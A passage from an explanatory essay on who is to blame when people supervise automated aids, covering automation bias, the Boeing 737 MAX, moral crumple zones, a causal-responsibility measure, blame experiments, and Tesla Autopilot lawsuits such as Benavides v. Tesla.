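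This study also combined names with reminders, and it tested understanding rather than driving. The researchers ran it to prepare for a larger study on real roads. The larger study would need to last long enough for the reminders to become familiar, because people pay less attention to a message they have seen many times. A driver who correctly answers a question about the display on the first day may no longer notice the display after a month.

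## When an unprepared user is to blame

Someone who misses an aid's failure has made a mistake but may not deserve blame. People are usually to blame for harm only if they knew, or should have known, that their actions could cause it and had a fair chance of preventing it. A person can also be at fault for lacking that knowledge or control. A driver who falls asleep has no control at the moment of the crash, but he is still to blame if he set out knowing that he was exhausted.

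The word "responsible" has several meanings, which can hide these questions. Douer and Meyer (2018) list four in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position, such as a driver's duty to supervise the car. Causal responsibility is what a person contributed to an outcome. Moral responsibility concerns praise and blame, and liability is legal responsibility. An employer who tells recruiters they are responsible for checking a dashboard gives them role responsibility. That doesn't mean they had much influence on the decision or deserve blame if it was wrong.

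### Four doctors who miss the same error

The doctor in the earlier example follows a diagnostic tool's suggestion of pneumonia, although the patient has a blood clot in the lung and the chart records a swollen calf. How much blame she deserves depends partly on her preparation and working conditions.

Lack of training is a stronger excuse when ordinary competence gives the user no hint of the failure. A doctor with no training in a tool has an excuse for not knowing how it fails, but she didn't need that training to read the patient's chart, and her medical education had already taught her what a swollen calf can mean. A new car owner has a better excuse, because nothing in ordinary driving suggests that a car which brakes smoothly for moving traffic may not brake for a stationary lorry.

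If the doctor has read that the tool often misses clots, she has less excuse for not looking at the chart. But the warning weakens her excuse only to the extent that a description of the failure helps people catch it. In Victor and colleagues' study, some drivers hit an obstacle in plain view even though they had learned the automation's limits beforehand. An organisation that has described a failure to its users has shown that they had some of the relevant knowledge, but not that they could act on it in time.

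A doctor who has practised on cases where the tool missed a clot has the least excuse for overlooking one, because she knew about the failure and had learned to catch it. In the Berlin spacecraft simulation, most students who had practised with faults the aid missed caught the first one in the test, while most of those who had only been warned overlooked it. Missing a failure is probably a personal lapse if most people with the same preparation catch it, but the preparation or the task is more likely to be at fault if most of them miss it. This is only a presumption, since many people can share a careless habit and a careful person can have one bad moment. Practice with one kind of failure also doesn't make missing another kind harder to excuse, because the benefit did not carry over in the Berlin experiments.

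Finally, a well-trained doctor may have the knowledge she needs but lack control, because she has so many patients that she has no time to open the chart. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count such cases as automation bias. They discuss reports that Israeli military analysts spent only a few seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, and argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system. On this view, much of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace. An overloaded user may still deserve some blame if she could have refused the work, asked for help or reported the problem.

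### Failing to check and deferring

A user with enough time can make a mistake by never looking at the evidence, or by looking at it and following the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues see never looking as possible negligence, because the user meant no harm but took less care than was reasonable in the situation, and should have known better given their role and the evidence available.

Nobody can check every output, so how much care is reasonable depends on the stakes, how often the aid errs and how long a check takes. A doctor who accepts a tool's suggestion of a harmless rash cream without reading the patient's old notes may be acting sensibly, even on the one occasion when the tool is wrong. She would be negligent if she prescribed a dangerous drug in the same way. A single missed error is therefore not enough to show negligence unless we also know how often a careful person would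 have checked.

Deference is harder to judge. Jovchevski and colleagues define it as treating the system's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from the system. They imagine a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges, knows the patient smoked heavily, and judges that it is probably not benign. The software classifies the nodule as benign, and she discharges the patient.

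They have two objections to this. The first is that she no longer governs her own actions, because she acts against what she believes. They admit that this applies only if she is confident in her judgement, since a less confident radiologist may sincerely believe that the software knows better. In the less confident radiologist's case, they would look for a pattern. If she keeps abandoning correct judgements for the software's wrong ones and never trusts it less, she may have stopped revising her beliefs in response to evidence.

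Their second objection concerns the patient. Organisations keep a human in high-stakes decisions so that someone will weigh the reasons that apply to the particular case and be able to justify the result. The system's being usually right is a reason to trust it, but not a reason specific to this nodule. Jovchevski and colleagues even think such an error is morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system, because the human was there to prevent it.

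One reply is that an aid's record is evidence about the current case. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and a doctor 80%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the software is right about 83% of the time. A patient who cared only about the right diagnosis would want the doctor to defer to the software. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on something they cannot verify.

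Deference is harder to defend when the user has a specific reason to doubt the output. In another of their examples, a loan officer follows a high-risk rating although he knows that the system learned from data containing too few people with irregular incomes, like this applicant. The system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in this case. Teaching users where an aid fails helps them catch errors, but it also exposes them to more blame when they miss one, because they now have the knowledge that makes deference unreasonable in those cases.

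It can also be hard to tell which failing a user is guilty of, because someone can open every reading without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students apparently did.

### The duty that comes with the role

The case for holding users responsible begins with their choice to accept the role. Nobody has to switch on partial driving automation. A driver who switches it on exposes pedestrians and other drivers to a risk they did not choose and cannot assess. If she does not know how the system fails, she can read the manual or drive the car herself. On this view, being unprepared is often no excuse, because the fault lies in taking on a task without preparing. We would say the same of someone who borrowed a lorry without knowing how to drive one.

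The user is also often the only person who can still prevent the harm. The engineers who designed the car are not there when the lorry appears. If the driver is allowed to say that supervision was the company's responsibility, nobody on the road has a clear duty to watch the car.

Another argument is that excusing users would make them less vigilant. The accountability experiments by Skitka and her co-workers support this, although Jovchevski and colleagues point out that errors did not fall when people had to answer only for a separate tracking task. But blaming users could also make them less vigilant. Awad and Levine (2020), whose experiments on blame appear below, worry that people may come to prefer systems they can blame, or learn not to correct a machine's mistake in case the correction makes them look guilty. They mention a suspicion that some judges rely on risk scores partly to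 shift responsibility if a released defendant commits a crime.

These arguments justify a duty of care, but they have limits. Accepting a role creates a fair duty only if the person could find out what the role involved. An employee who must use a new tool or lose her job has also chosen it less freely than a driver who presses a button for convenience.

The argument from vigilance depends on people being able to avoid blame by taking more care. Being careful protects users less if they are also blamed for failures that no amount of care would have caught. Excusing an overloaded doctor does not give a doctor with plenty of time a reason to relax. Mosier's 1998 study of airline pilots showed that accountability does not always change behaviour. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted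 responsibility, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

If excusing users makes them careless, blaming them for everything may do the same to designers, whose decisions affect every copy of the product.

### The human who absorbs the blame

Users may also get more than their share of blame because they were closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

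One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Headlines blamed human error, and the presidential commission also stressed it. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. The accident began with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

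Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but by then the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action set off an alarm. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

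Elish also argues that aviation rules make it more likely that the pilot is blamed. A United States regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

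A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Video showed the driver looking down shortly before the impact. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking did not operate while Uber's system was driving.

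The operators still bear some of the blame. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse and that the Air France pilots should have been able to recover from the stall. Also, not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public.

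The idea of a moral crumple zone is therefore most useful as a warning against early verdicts. To show that an operator has taken too much blame, we must first establish how much the operator deserved, which again depends on knowledge and control. One party's fault also does not necessarily reduce another's. Airbus's delay in replacing a sensor does not by itself reduce the fault of a pilot who mishandled a stall, but an alarm that misled him does, because it affected what he could reasonably have known.

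### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing left an automated function of the 737 MAX out of pilots' manuals and training. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on the two planes were killed.

Both aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval, so it was not a decision aid, but it relied on them to notice and counter its failures, as partial driving automation relies on drivers. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee said in a statement, reported in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, that MCAS on the Lion Air flight used a single sensor that gave wrong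 readings. The committee added that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS".

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating how this came about. Its Democratic staff's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames technical design flaws, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to JURIST's summary of the findings, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), one of those assumptions concerned pilots who were unfamiliar with MCAS.

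Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra training. Krisher (2020), reporting the committee's findings for the Associated Press, describes a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines under which Boeing would have had to cut $1 million from the price of each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said that Boeing staff agreed at a meeting in 2013 never to talk about MCAS outside the company. He also said that the training manuals had listed MCAS until an authorised representative approved its removal. Within Boeing, however, the system's name appeared half a million times in emails and other internal documents, according to a commentator quoted in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

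The Indonesian investigators' final report listed nine contributing factors, not all of them Boeing's. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, describes Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that also required the other factors. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that, before publishing the final report, the investigators told families that deficiencies in the crew's communication and manual control had contributed to the crash. It also reports that the airline should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights. But in The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*, the committee's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, defends the airline's staff, saying that they did their jobs with the information they had.

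These findings are compatible. The Lion Air pilots can deserve criticism for how they communicated and flew, which their training covered, but they do not deserve blame for failing to recognise a malfunction in a system that nobody had told them about. Unlike a driver who hasn't read the manual, they could not have learned about the system by studying harder, because Boeing had left the information out. The excuse is less clear-cut for the Ethiopian crew because, by the time of their flight, the FAA had issued an emergency directive and Boeing had sent airlines a message about the system, though a message prepares pilots much less well than practice in a simulator.

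Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with FAA regulations. The House report treats this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. Compliance matters less for blame than what Boeing knew. It knew about the function and the decision not to describe it, and could have changed that decision at any time before the first crash.

### Whether anyone can answer for the outcome

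Boeing's role was easy to identify because people had made decisions about MCAS that were on record. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that automation can create a responsibility gap, where it is unclear whether any human should answer for what a system does. The problem is most serious for systems that learn from data, because their designers cannot predict everything they will do and their users understand them even less. If blame requires knowledge and control, perhaps nobody has enough of either to be blamed.

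The gap is probably narrower than this suggests. A company may not be able to predict which lorry its software will miss, but it can foresee that the software will miss some. It still chooses whether to sell the product, where to let it run, and what to tell its users. It can be held responsible for taking that risk even if it could not have foreseen the particular accident.

Another reply is to design systems so that someone can always answer for them. This is the aim of meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses a version by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons and expectations of the people involved, such as a driver's expectation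 that it will obey certain traffic rules. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its behaviour.

Suryana and colleagues applied these conditions to 103 earlier interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. The systems often did not meet the tracking condition, for example in bad weather or on poor roads. Tracing was uneven because drivers varied in confidence and did not follow the safety instructions consistently. The interviewers had recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, so the results may not describe ordinary owners.

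Tesla had told users of the beta version that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they must always pay attention. A driver who accepts those terms has accepted responsibility, but may still not understand when the car will go wrong. Tracing requires both acceptance and understanding. If a company has not trained drivers well enough to supervise the system, it cannot satisfy this condition by pointing to them, and someone in the company has to meet it instead. An unprepared user therefore need not leave a responsibility gap, provided that the people who released the system understood it well enough to answer for it.

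### Measuring a user's causal share

If several parties contribute to a decision, it would be useful to know how much the user contributed. Douer and Meyer propose a measure based on information theory:

Share = H(Z | the aid's variables) / H(Z)

Z is the action actually taken, such as whether to treat a patient or fire at a target. It is not the harm that follows. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

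H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible action. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the aid measured, concluded and recommended. Douer and Meyer attribute all of this remaining uncertainty to the user. The user's share is 0 if the aid's output completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of the aid.

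Take an aid that says yes and no equally often, and a user who departs from its advice at random 10% of the time. The final actions are also half yes and half no, so H(Z) is one bit. Once we know the advice, there is a 90% chance that the user followed it and a 10% chance that the user did the opposite. The remaining uncertainty is

−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The user's share is therefore about 47%, although the user added only noise. The table compares this user with three others, assuming that 5% of the aid's yes answers and 5% of its no answers are wrong.

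| User | Causal share | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 0% | 5% |
| Departs from it at random 10% of the time | 47% | 14% |
| Overrides it exactly when it is wrong | 29% | 0% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 95% |

The perfect supervisor has a smaller share than the random one. The user who reverses every recommendation has no share, because anyone who knew the aid's recommendation could predict the user's action. The measure shows how much the user's actions vary independently of the aid. It does not distinguish good interventions from bad ones, so it cannot measure merit or blame.

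The calculated share of responsibility can still help designers find out whether a supervisor has any real influence. For their main example, an autonomous weapon that needs a human decision, Douer and Meyer assume an ideal user who knows how good the aid is and weighs its advice rationally. If the aid's sensitivity (d') is more than twice the user's, the user's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times the user's, the share is close to zero. If the two are equally good, the share ranges from about 40% to 80% and is higher when both are poor. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human "in the loop" may satisfy a rule while leaving that person with little influence, and may expose the person to unjustified liability and self-blame. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), they also compare the calculated share with people's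 actual contribution and with how responsible they feel.

However, a small share does not in itself excuse the user. If an aid like that in the table erred only once in 1,000 cases, a supervisor who caught every error would have a share of about 1% but might prevent every accident. The share is an average over many decisions, whereas blame usually concerns one.

Douer and Meyer describe an earlier model for single events. It sets a person's causal responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the person's action to affect the outcome. If a car fails to brake and the driver could have prevented the crash by braking, N is zero and the driver's responsibility is 1. So a driver whose average share of responsibility is tiny could still have full causal responsibility for the crash. Neither figure accounts for whether the driver knew about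 the danger or had a fair chance to react.

### How people assign blame

People who judge crashes of partially automated cars seem to give surprisingly little weight to the driver's ability to avoid them. For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each a short story. In it, a car drives itself successfully for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. In some stories the driver had been watching the road. In others she had been distracted for seconds or minutes, by the entertainment system or by her own wandering thoughts.

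On 100-point scales, participants rated the driver's awareness and ability to take control, then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were. They gave the driver about 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 more than the manufacturer. They understood that distraction made the driver less able to take over, but they did not hold her less responsible for that reason. Given the margin of error, a driver rated 50 points less able would have received at most about 12 points less responsibility.

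Holding drivers responsible may be reasonable when they chose to read the news, because they decided to give up control. It is harder to justify when their minds wandered, because long periods of supervision make wandering likely and people do not choose it. Participants still held these drivers about as responsible as the others. Many explained that the driver had chosen to use the automation and should have known what it required, which is the argument from accepting a role.

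The wording of the question may account for some of this. Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was, and deliberately left the word open to its legal, causal, moral and role-based meanings. A participant could give the driver 90 points because supervising was her job, without thinking she deserved much blame. Most participants had rarely or never driven a partially automated car, and the researchers told them nothing about how hard supervision is. Further research could test whether people who know how hard it is judge drivers differently.

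In five studies, Awad and Levine asked people to judge blame and causal responsibility after reading about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When one made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, people blamed the human more.

That gap varied greatly. On a 100-point scale, it was about 17 points in the first two studies and 11 in a study that presented the crash as a newspaper article. When the researchers repeated the newspaper version with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was only 2.6 points. The gap in Beckers and colleagues' study may have been much larger because the car in their story detected its limit and requested help, whereas the machine in Awad and Levine's stories made an outright mistake.

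People also blamed the machine less when a human was supervising it. In one of the studies, a self-driving car received 76 points of blame when it had no human supervisor and 60 when a human was supposed to be supervising it. Adding a supervisor partly shielded the technology, which is close to what Elish describes. This shift in blame could be rational, because a company might reasonably expect a supervisor to catch some failures. But the stories did not address whether the supervisor was able to do so.

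Awad and Levine fear that juries will share this tendency and let manufacturers off too lightly, which would give manufacturers less reason to improve their cars. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for a prediction about juries, who hear detailed evidence about both the driver and the design.

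## Liability when driver assistance fails

After a crash with driver assistance switched on, an injured person can sue the driver, the car's maker or both. Many of the decisions on how to divide responsibility between them have come from American courts, often in suits against Tesla, whose Autopilot is a partial driving automation system (Level 2).

### The claims an injured person can bring

The claim against the driver is normally for negligence. Negligence is often easy to prove, because the driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road whether the system is on or off.

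Claims against the maker concern the car's design and what the company said about it. Florida law has two tests for a defective design, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

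A failure-to-warn claim requires a danger that is not obvious, an inadequate warning and an injury caused by that inadequacy. A misrepresentation claim usually requires a false statement that somebody relied on. A bystander can sue over a bad design or a missing warning without having bought the car, but will struggle to show reliance on an advertisement she never saw.

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame. If losses are $10 million and the jury finds the driver 67% at fault and the maker 33%, an injured bystander in Florida can collect $3.3 million from the maker and has to seek the rest from the driver. If the driver is the one injured, he would recover $3.3 million in California but nothing in Florida, where a 2023 law bars most claims by people who are more than half to blame for their own injuries.

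### The crash in Benavides v. Tesla

The best-documented case arose from a crash on a country road in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which determined what claims could go to a jury.

George McGee was driving home in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The system limited itself to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on a call to an airline when he dropped his phone and reached down to the floor. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon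 Angulo.

McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at that speed. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact and gave only a visual alert.

Angulo and Benavides's family argued that the design was defective in three ways. The first was that Autopilot worked on that road at all. The manual said its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, and Cadillac already confined a similar system to suitable roads.

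The second was weak monitoring. After repeated warnings, the car would lock a driver out of Autopilot, which the order calls a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system.

The third alleged defect was that the car failed to warn or brake for obstacles it had detected.

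In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It said it had designed emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, because a car that also reacted to objects outside the lane would brake for hazards that did not exist. This is a serious answer to the third complaint, since needless braking can itself cause a collision. It is a weaker answer to the other two, because a car doesn't have to recognise a parked Tahoe to block Autopilot on a country road or to keep a driver locked out after his twentieth strikeout.

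Tesla had a better argument about causation. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. The court still sent the design claim to the jury, because an injury can have more than one legal cause and there was evidence that Autopilot had made McGee complacent.

### What McGee thought the car would do

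McGee's testimony helped both sides. He said he had known that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that noticing stop signs was his job, and that the car would not always stop. Tesla argued that he therefore needed no warning.

But he also said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes. He believed that if there was a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it". The plaintiffs argued that this was why he felt able to look away.

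Both accounts can be true. McGee knew his duty as a driver but misunderstood one of the system's limits. The court made nearly the same distinction when it held that accepting responsibility for the car did not prove he understood that it might fail to brake when he wasn't looking. A message had reminded him of his duty every time he switched on the steering function, but he still looked away. One case can't settle whether lessons should concentrate on duty or on limits, but it shows that a driver can learn his duty without understanding the system's limits.

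The order also says the plaintiffs had evidence that letting people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and "without any training" was unreasonably dangerous. The order allowed a jury to consider that argument but did not create a duty for car makers to train their customers.

### When a warning in the manual protects the maker

A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of driving without looking. Judge Beth Bloom thought the question was instead whether an ordinary consumer would realise that Autopilot could not be trusted to avoid a collision. She left that question to the jury because Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers.

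Bloom then considered the warnings. The messages on the car's display told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention injury or death. Under Florida law, that made them instructions and not adequate warnings. The manual, however, said that above 50 mph the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle in some situations, and that depending on it to avoid a collision could result in serious injury or death. She described the manual's warnings as apparently accurate, clear and unambiguous.

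McGee had never read the manual's warnings. In Florida, this normally defeats a failure-to-warn claim, because better wording cannot help someone who doesn't read it, but an exception applies if the maker is to blame for the warning going unread. The plaintiffs argued that the manual was hard to find because it existed only on the touchscreen, and Judge Bloom let the jury decide.

Tesla later pointed out that McGee had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either. That makes it doubtful that a printed copy would have changed anything. The plaintiffs had also cited his testimony that he would probably have expected the car to stop even after reading the manual. This suggests that the manual's wording was too weak to correct his belief, but it undermines the claim that easier access to the manual would have prevented the crash.

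Under the usual rule, a maker may be safer from liability with a strong warning that nobody reads than with a weak one that everybody reads, although neither prepares the driver. Warnings can also help a company avoid punitive damages. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled them out in *Tesla v. Banner*, a case over another Autopilot crash. As quoted by Tesla, the court noted that the company had "repeatedly warned against misuse".

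Bloom dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation because there was no evidence that Benavides or Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said. What McGee might have believed could not substitute for their own reliance.

### How a 33% share became $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The table takes Tesla's shares of the losses from Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and the total losses from Tesla's motion and Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The figure for the Benavides losses is the total minus Angulo's losses.

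| | Total | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from Benavides's death | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's losses | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| All compensatory damages | about $129 million | about $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |

The driver, McGee, was assigned the other 67% of the compensatory damages, about $86 million. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla does not have to make up any shortfall. The jury put most of the fault on the driver, as people usually do in experiments on blame, but it also held Tesla partly responsible.

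Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so the jury imposed them on Tesla alone, and its 33% share of the fault did not reduce them. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For car makers, the standard is a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Before the trial, Bloom found enough evidence of such disregard for a jury to consider. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had recommended that makers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and there was evidence that Tesla could have done so and chose not to.

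### The challenge to the verdict

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and that evidence about Musk's statements, other accidents and Tesla's handling of the crash data had prejudiced the jury. Bloom refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, and Insurance Journal reports that she found no new arguments in Tesla's request.

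Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They ask the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the finding of liability stands, they ask the court to strike the punitive damages or at least limit them to three times the "net" compensatory damages.

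The word "net" affects about $72 million of the $200 million award. A limit of three times Tesla's own $42.6 million would reduce the award to $128 million, while a limit of three times the full $129 million would be $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

The three states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The Chamber of Commerce similarly argues that makers will leave out new safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. Electrek answers that the threat of such awards makes it costly for a company to oversell its system. Both effects are plausible. A narrower ruling on punitive damages would address the concern about innovation while leaving the finding of fault in place.

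The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, so the verdict could be reversed. Even if it is upheld, the jury's 33% allocation of fault would not bind juries in other cases.

### Mendoza v. Tesla and the name "Autopilot"

The Mendoza case was mainly about what Tesla had told its customers. On 18 February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, was using Autopilot in his 2014 Model S on a Californian motorway when the car hit a fire engine at about 70 mph, killing him and seriously injuring his brother. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, the plaintiffs said he believed the car "would drive itself", and Tesla said he had ignored warnings in the manual and on the road.

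In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading". He ruled before either side had to prove anything, at a stage when a judge assumes that the complaint's allegations are true. These included claims that Tesla's own employees had worried about the name and that German regulators had asked for a different one. Chhabria therefore let Mendoza's family try to prove that the name was misleading, but he did not find that it had misled Mendoza.

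The judge also allowed claims based on Musk's statements, such as that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. But the family had not specified in their complaint which of these statements Mendoza had relied on, and they would have needed evidence for each one they wanted to use. The judge dismissed another claim, that Tesla had concealed information, but let the family amend it.

Reliance is especially hard to prove when the driver has died and cannot say what he had read or heard. General evidence about the name is also limited. In the Benavides case, Cummings admitted that she had no scientific study showing that "Autopilot" confused users, and the AAA Foundation's experiment did not test a name on its own. Tesla's own survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, a small share that could still mean many people on the road.

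The same problem affects claims by buyers who were never in a crash. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla wants an appeals court to break up a class action over its advertising, arguing that nothing proves every member saw the statement at issue.

Tesla settled the Mendoza case on confidential terms in September 2026, so no jury will decide whether the name "Autopilot" misled Mendoza, whether the warnings should have corrected his belief, or how to divide the fault.

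Tesla also settled with the family of a driver named Huang, who was playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the company settled another suit, over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 by a car using its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. A settlement spares the family years of appeals, but it is not an admission of fault, and outsiders learn little about how the driver understood the system. The safety regulator's investigation, which began after the Arizona crash, can continue without a lawsuit.

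Many cases settle, so the few that reach a verdict don't reliably show how often manufacturers are at fault. According to Marquette University Law School, Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

### When the driver overrides the system

A driver may say that the automation was in control when he had overridden it with a pedal. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, reports that the driver told the sheriff's office an automated system was engaged. The woman's family sued both him and Tesla within a week.

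The NTSB later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and that this "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. No court has yet divided the fault, but the finding makes it much harder to sustain a claim that Autopilot steered or sped into the house. The family could still argue that a safer car would have ignored full acceleration towards a wall, though that complaint concerns a different safeguard.

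McGee had also pressed the accelerator, by no more than 20%, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had disabled the braking. "Overriding" can therefore mean taking over completely or only taking over one function while the car keeps steering. A driver who doesn't know the difference may think he has more help than he does. About a minute before the crash, McGee's car had shown a message that the cruise control would not brake.

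### Rules that assign responsibility in advance

Lawsuits settle responsibility years after a crash. Regulators can instead specify in advance what the manufacturer must do and what the driver is responsible for.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, is a technical standard for partial driving automation. A car model must meet it before sale in countries that apply it, including European Union members. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind it.

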